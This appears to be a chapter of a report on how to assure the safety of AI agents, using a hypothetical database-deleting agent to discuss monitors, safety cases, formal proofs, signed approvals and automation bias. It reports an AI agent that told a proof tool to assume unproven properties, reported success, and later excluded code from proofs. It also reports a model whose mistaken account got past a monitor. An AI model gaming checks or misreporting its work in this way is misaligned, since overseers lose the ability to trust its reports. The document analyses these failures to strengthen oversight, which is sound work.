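### Watching reasoning and watching effects

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may detect a harmful plan early. If the agent writes that it will delete the bookings table once it has freed some memory, the monitor can warn somebody before the agent writes the command. The reasoning can also explain an action that looks harmless by itself. But it may leave out what influenced the agent, and if the agent is sincerely mistaken, the monitor reads the same bad argument that convinced the agent.

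A monitor that watches effects tracks changes such as which tables disappeared and which programs then failed. For example, the company could record every request for a table that no longer exists. If the billing program requests a deleted table the next morning, the company learns that the table was still in use, even if the agent, the monitor and the owner had all classified it as an unused copy. This evidence comes from the billing program, so it doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

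Some effects are hard to recognise, though. A misleading message to the owner looks like any other message, and a program that runs once a year won't reveal the mistake within 30 days. Using both kinds of monitor makes sense because they are likely to miss different cases. To help keep them from missing the same ones, the monitor that watches effects should not see the agent's explanation before it gives its verdict.

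### Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power

No single test or monitor covers everything, so engineers combine evidence from several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and military aviation later adopted them. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence for each at the bottom.

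The database company's main claim might be that its agent will destroy needed data less than once in ten years. One supporting claim would be that the gate blocks the deletion of any table on the protected list, with the proof as evidence. Another would be that the list is complete, with regular checks of the records as evidence. A third might be that somebody will notice any wrong deletion within 30 days. Setting out the argument this way shows which claims have little evidence.

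A safety case does not supply missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that aviation authorities required extremely low failure rates but accepted proof of good working practices for software instead, because nobody could demonstrate that software met those rates. UK nuclear regulators were more cautious. Their guidelines said not to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

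Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but their argument depends on careful decisions throughout design, and they keep revising it until the aircraft is retired. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

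Safety cases may also suit AI less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI agents lack. Frequent revision is therefore more important, but each revision has less past experience to draw on.

### Anthropic's argument from August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one of the most detailed published arguments of this kind. Part of it concerns the risk that a misaligned model will use its access inside an organisation to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. The report covers models up to mid-July 2026, including Mythos 5, and rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in Anthropic's previous report.

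The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. Three others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic also discusses how it trained the models, which answers part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues.

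Several of these claims depend on the first, so if it is wrong, they all become weaker. Anthropic takes the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that there is none, which is reasonable only if its models couldn't have hidden the evidence. Its confidence in its monitors depends on the same assumption. Anthropic does acknowledge, among the argument's limitations, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

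Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible harm. For reversible harm, it expects that a model would have to make many attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would have about a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if it relied on the same mistaken premise every time, it could miss all ten.

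Mistaken beliefs weaken the argument in another way. The claim about covert capabilities concerns models that undermine oversight on purpose, but an agent with a convincing mistaken account can get past a monitor even if it has no ability to hide what it is doing. Mythos 5 wrote openly about its actions during its break-in, and its mistaken account still persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic published that finding in September, a month after the risk report.

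Outside reviewers have found problems in other parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this. METR reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument about misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

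Anthropic states its eight claims in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that a claim about reliability should come with a failure rate and a degree of confidence, because these determine how much evidence the claim needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Nobody can calculate such a number for a risk described only as "low".

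## What must be true outside the model for a guarantee to hold

A proof about a gate gives the database company a more exact claim than a risk rated "low", but the claim holds only if the company's assumptions about the trusted base, the things outside the agent that the proof relies on, are correct. For the database gate, the trusted base consists of the rule it enforces, its code, the operating system and hardware it runs on, the records it consults, and the people who can approve a deletion or change the rule. It does not include the agent's beliefs, but critics doubt that the company can make all of its assumptions hold.

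### The specification

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and then verified with a proof tool called GNATprove. One of the programs was for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In the formula for the session keys, the agent swapped two inputs that the standard puts in a fixed order. Every proof passed in GNATprove, and the opening exchange with an independent SSH program appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs ruled out errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads, but nobody had stated the order of the inputs as a property to prove.

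In another program, for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, the agent encoded messages in a way that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof and the standard tests for that version, and only the tests for larger versions exposed the fault. Philipp found both faults in testing, not in use. If the SSH program had been tested only against a copy of itself, both ends would have swapped the same inputs and the test would have passed.

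AI agents can also look for faults in specifications. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build verified software, lets them prove that a specification is defective. This audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of 43 code repositories. The largest group, seven specifications, left out a necessary condition on the inputs. However, the method finds only specifications that no program could meet, that contradict each other, or that the reference program fails, so it would miss a rule that protects an incomplete list of tables.

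The most damaging mistakes in a specification may be about where the danger lies. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if a specification puts a trust boundary in the wrong place, a proof will confirm the misplaced boundary. For example, a rule about tables would not have saved the storage volume at PocketOS, because the rule assumes that the agent cannot access the hosting account. Writing the specification at least forces somebody to state that assumption, and an engineer who reads it may remember that the hosting password is in a file the agent can open.

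### The seL4 kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which memory and devices each program can use. An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel might be able to alter the gate or steal its database password. Moon and Varshney give the example of Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and could give a program privileges it should not have.

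seL4 is a small kernel whose developers wanted to rule out such flaws by proof. They proved that its C code behaves as its specification describes, and for some processors they extended the proof to the compiled program. Other proofs establish integrity, meaning that one program cannot change another's data without authorisation, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn the data either. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, 17 years after the first seL4 proof.

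According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, the first verified version had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest.

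seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains to be trusted:

- a few hundred lines of assembly code, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the processor, which must work as the formal model describes
- any device that writes to memory directly, as many network cards do, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

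The developers also admit that the part of the argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory depends on whether they found all the necessary conditions themselves. They think the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than a mistake in the proof.

The confidentiality proof is also limited to the ways of leaking information that appear in the hardware model, and the developers know that some are missing. For example, a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, leak data through such timing effects. They did not contradict the seL4 theorem, because it did not cover timing. Researchers are now working to extend the proofs to timing, but this requires processors with suitable features.

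seL4's integrity proof does not depend on the assumption about leaks, and the database company cares mainly about integrity. But a leak could still reveal the gate's password, and an agent that had the password could reach the database without going through the gate. Instead of adopting a verified kernel, the company could run the gate on a separate machine and keep the password only there. A flaw in the agent's own machine would then be less serious. The company would still have to trust the gate's machine, the database software and whoever controls the hosting account.

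### Cheaper proofs

The gate's own code is now the easiest layer to verify, because AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long, but nobody had to read it, because a small program called the proof checker's kernel checks each step. The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs.

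Philipp estimates that supervising the AI agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. This estimate rests on a single comparison, in which verifying one encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision and a junior developer had needed about six weeks to verify a similar one. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, whose team had proved them by hand.

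People still need to check the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. A reviewer who could check 100 lines an hour would need about six and a half working weeks for the trusted part and more than 30 working years for the proof.

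In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic and Theorem proved too little about each library. To avoid writing new specifications, the project used test programs that developers had already written, and proved that each one finishes without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes. But such a test usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library. Lim and colleagues construct an example in which the test opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds even though the library has a bug that appears only on a second read.

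Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 at a time. After the first read, 24 bytes are left. The library should reduce the second request to 24, but it compares the request with the total of 64, allows all 40, and reads 16 bytes past the end. A proof about the database gate could miss a similar bug if it covered only the first request after the gate starts, which is why the proof by induction over any number of actions matters. Lim and colleagues have published test programs that allow every legal series of calls to 29 libraries, though they expect proofs about these programs to be harder.

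Once proofs are easy to produce, one new problem is that an AI agent may get round the checker. When Philipp's agent could not prove some properties, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp banned it. The agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Some exclusions are legitimate, so Philipp still relies on written instructions and review.

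The checker may also have bugs. Lean, which Sistla and colleagues and Garby and colleagues used for their proofs about agents, had bugs in its kernel that could have let it accept a false theorem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in this kernel, and links to two reports on such bugs from August. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close supervision. The original kernel checked that proof, so the two are not fully independent, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different code. Passing these checks does not show that the theorem is the one the company needed.

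### Facts that do not come from the agent

To keep errors out of the records the gate uses, the company can use sources that the agent cannot change and that are unlikely to contain the agent's mistake.

One such source is a label that another system sets when it creates a table. The program that sets up live services would label its tables as live, and the one that makes test copies would label its tables as copies. The agent's account could read the labels but not edit them, and the gate would treat any unlabelled table as live. But a label can go out of date, for instance when a billing program starts to read a table that began as a copy.

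When a person has to decide, the company can require a signed approval. The owner's device holds a private key and uses it to sign an exact message, such as "delete table 4127, version 9, once, before 5 p.m. today". The gate checks the signature with the matching public key. The agent can deliver the message, but if it changes the table number, the signature no longer matches. The gate also rejects automatic acknowledgements and the agent's sincere claim that the owner agreed. The signature shows only that someone with the owner's key approved this deletion, so it gives no protection if the agent can use the key or if the owner is wrong.

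Labels and approvals can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the owner approves deleting a table at 9 o'clock, a billing program starts reading it at 10, and the agent sends the command at 11. The gate has to check again just before deleting the table. It first locks the table so that no other program can use it. It then confirms that the version is the one the owner approved, searches the database's log for recent reads, and deletes the table only if it finds none. If it searched the log before locking the table, a program could start using the table in between.

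The log must go back more than a year to include a program that runs annually. The company would then have to keep each unused copy for at least that long, which defeats part of the purpose of deleting copies. Searching only the last month of the log would free storage sooner but miss the annual program.

### Approval by people

Signed approval is only as good as the owner's judgement, and experiments suggest that people often follow bad advice from a computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

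| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show exactly how often the radiologists accepted the bad advice, because someone could reject the suggestion and choose a different wrong category.

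Advice can still help on average. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British family doctors 20 prescribing cases and recorded their decisions before and after they saw a computer's advice, some of which was wrong. The advice changed a wrong decision into a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 5.2%. This is a net benefit if both kinds of change matter equally. The same rates would leave the database company much worse off, because it loses about 1,000 times as much from deleting a live table as it gains from deleting a copy.

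Neither experiment involved people approving an agent's actions. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of the programming agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure is not an error rate, but it does suggest that approval becomes routine. If 2% of deletion requests concern tables that somebody needs, an owner who approves every request without reading it will be right 98% of the time and may see no reason to be more careful.

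The company could measure the owner's error rate by occasionally sending requests to delete tables it knows are live, with the gate set to block these deletions even if the owner approves them. It could also show the owner the label and the log of recent reads before the agent's explanation, or leave the explanation out, so that a sincerely mistaken agent is less likely to persuade the owner.

The trusted base also includes administrators who can edit the protected list or switch off the gate. *After Cheap Discovery* points out that when code fails a proof, an organisation can fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof passes, and that weakening the specification is easy to mistake for sound engineering judgement. It recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. The database company could require two administrators to sign any removal from the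 protected list, but the second signature adds little if both rely on the same report from the agent.

### An audit of the database agent

Suppose the company adopts all these measures. The gate blocks the deletion of any table on the protected list. The agent may remove copies it made, but needs the owner's signature to remove any other table. The gate checks the log when the agent acts and keeps every removed table for 30 days. An audit would sort the company's claims as follows.

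| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No request through the gate removes a listed table | Can be proved | The gate's model of the database, the proof checker, the operating system and the hardware |
| The gate removes other people's unlisted tables only with a valid signature | Can be proved | The owner's key staying out of the agent's reach |
| The gate never erases a removed table within 30 days | Can be proved | Nothing else erasing the storage |
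| The agent has no route to the data except through the gate | Can only be estimated | Searches for stray passwords, and attempts by a hired team to get round the gate |
| The protected list includes every live table | Can only be estimated | Checks on a random sample of tables |
| The owner refuses requests to delete needed tables | Can only be estimated | Planted requests |
| Somebody notices a wrong deletion within 30 days | Can only be estimated | Practice runs and past incidents |
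| The agent never believes that a live table is a copy | No support | – |
| The agent never misleads the owner | No support | – |
| Nobody will ever need a table that the agent deleted | No support | – |

The three provable claims all depend on the fourth, that the agent has no other route to the data. The company cannot prove the fourth by searching for stray passwords, because a search could miss some. It can make the claim more credible by giving the agent a new account whose only permission is to contact the gate, which leaves the company far fewer places to search.

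Requiring signatures for more tables loses more value and takes more of the owner's time. Suppose the agent finds 10,000 unused tables in a year. It made 6,000 of them itself, and nobody needs those, so it asks only about the other 4,000. Somebody needs 80 of these, none of which are on the protected list or in the log, and the other 3,920 are copies nobody needs. Asking about a copy loses 0.1 compared with deleting it without asking, so asking about all 3,920 loses 392, or about 4% of what a perfectly informed agent could achieve. If each request takes the owner two minutes, the 4,000 requests take about 133 hours a year. Asking about all 10,000 tables would lose 992 and take about 333 hours.

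The owner's mistakes may cost just as much. If the owner wrongly approves one in 20 of the requests for needed tables, the gate removes four of them. Without the 30-day delay, the company would lose about 4,000. With the delay, and if somebody notices nine in ten wrong deletions in time, the average loss is

0.4 × 1,000 + 3.6 × 2 = 407.

The radiology results suggest that the owner could approve half of the bad requests. If that happened, the average loss would rise tenfold to about 4,070, and the company would gain more from better approvals or a longer delay than from further proofs about the gate.

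### The same audit for a research assistant

Now suppose the company replaces the database agent with an open-ended research assistant. It searches the web, writes and runs programs, emails outside experts and produces reports that managers use to make decisions.

The claim about listed tables can still hold. If the assistant has no database password and cannot access the machine that runs the gate, it cannot delete a table itself, however confused it is. The company can also cap its spending or keep it from sending files labelled as secret. But these limits cover only harmful actions that somebody has thought of and that the assistant's work does not require.

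Most of the other claims in the audit become meaningless. No protected list covers everything that a program or an email could damage. Signing every web request and command would take the owner about as long as doing the research. A 30-day delay works for tables because the company can restore them, but it cannot take back an email that somebody has read, and few experts will wait 30 days for a question. The company can use labels and logs to check whether a program has read a table, but it has no database that records whether a new scientific claim is true.

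The company also can't use a gate to enforce the rule "No false or misleading statement in a report", because Moon and Varshney's method leaves out properties that depend on what words mean. The company can only estimate how accurate the assistant is. If a report contains 200 factual statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking every statement at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

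The company could restore more of the guarantee by removing the assistant's email and web access and letting it run programs only in a sealed environment. The assistant could still be useful for reading stored documents, doing calculations and writing reports, but it could not look up this week's results or ask the person who obtained them. Managers would still receive its reports and could act on a false statement in them, using permissions the assistant lacks.
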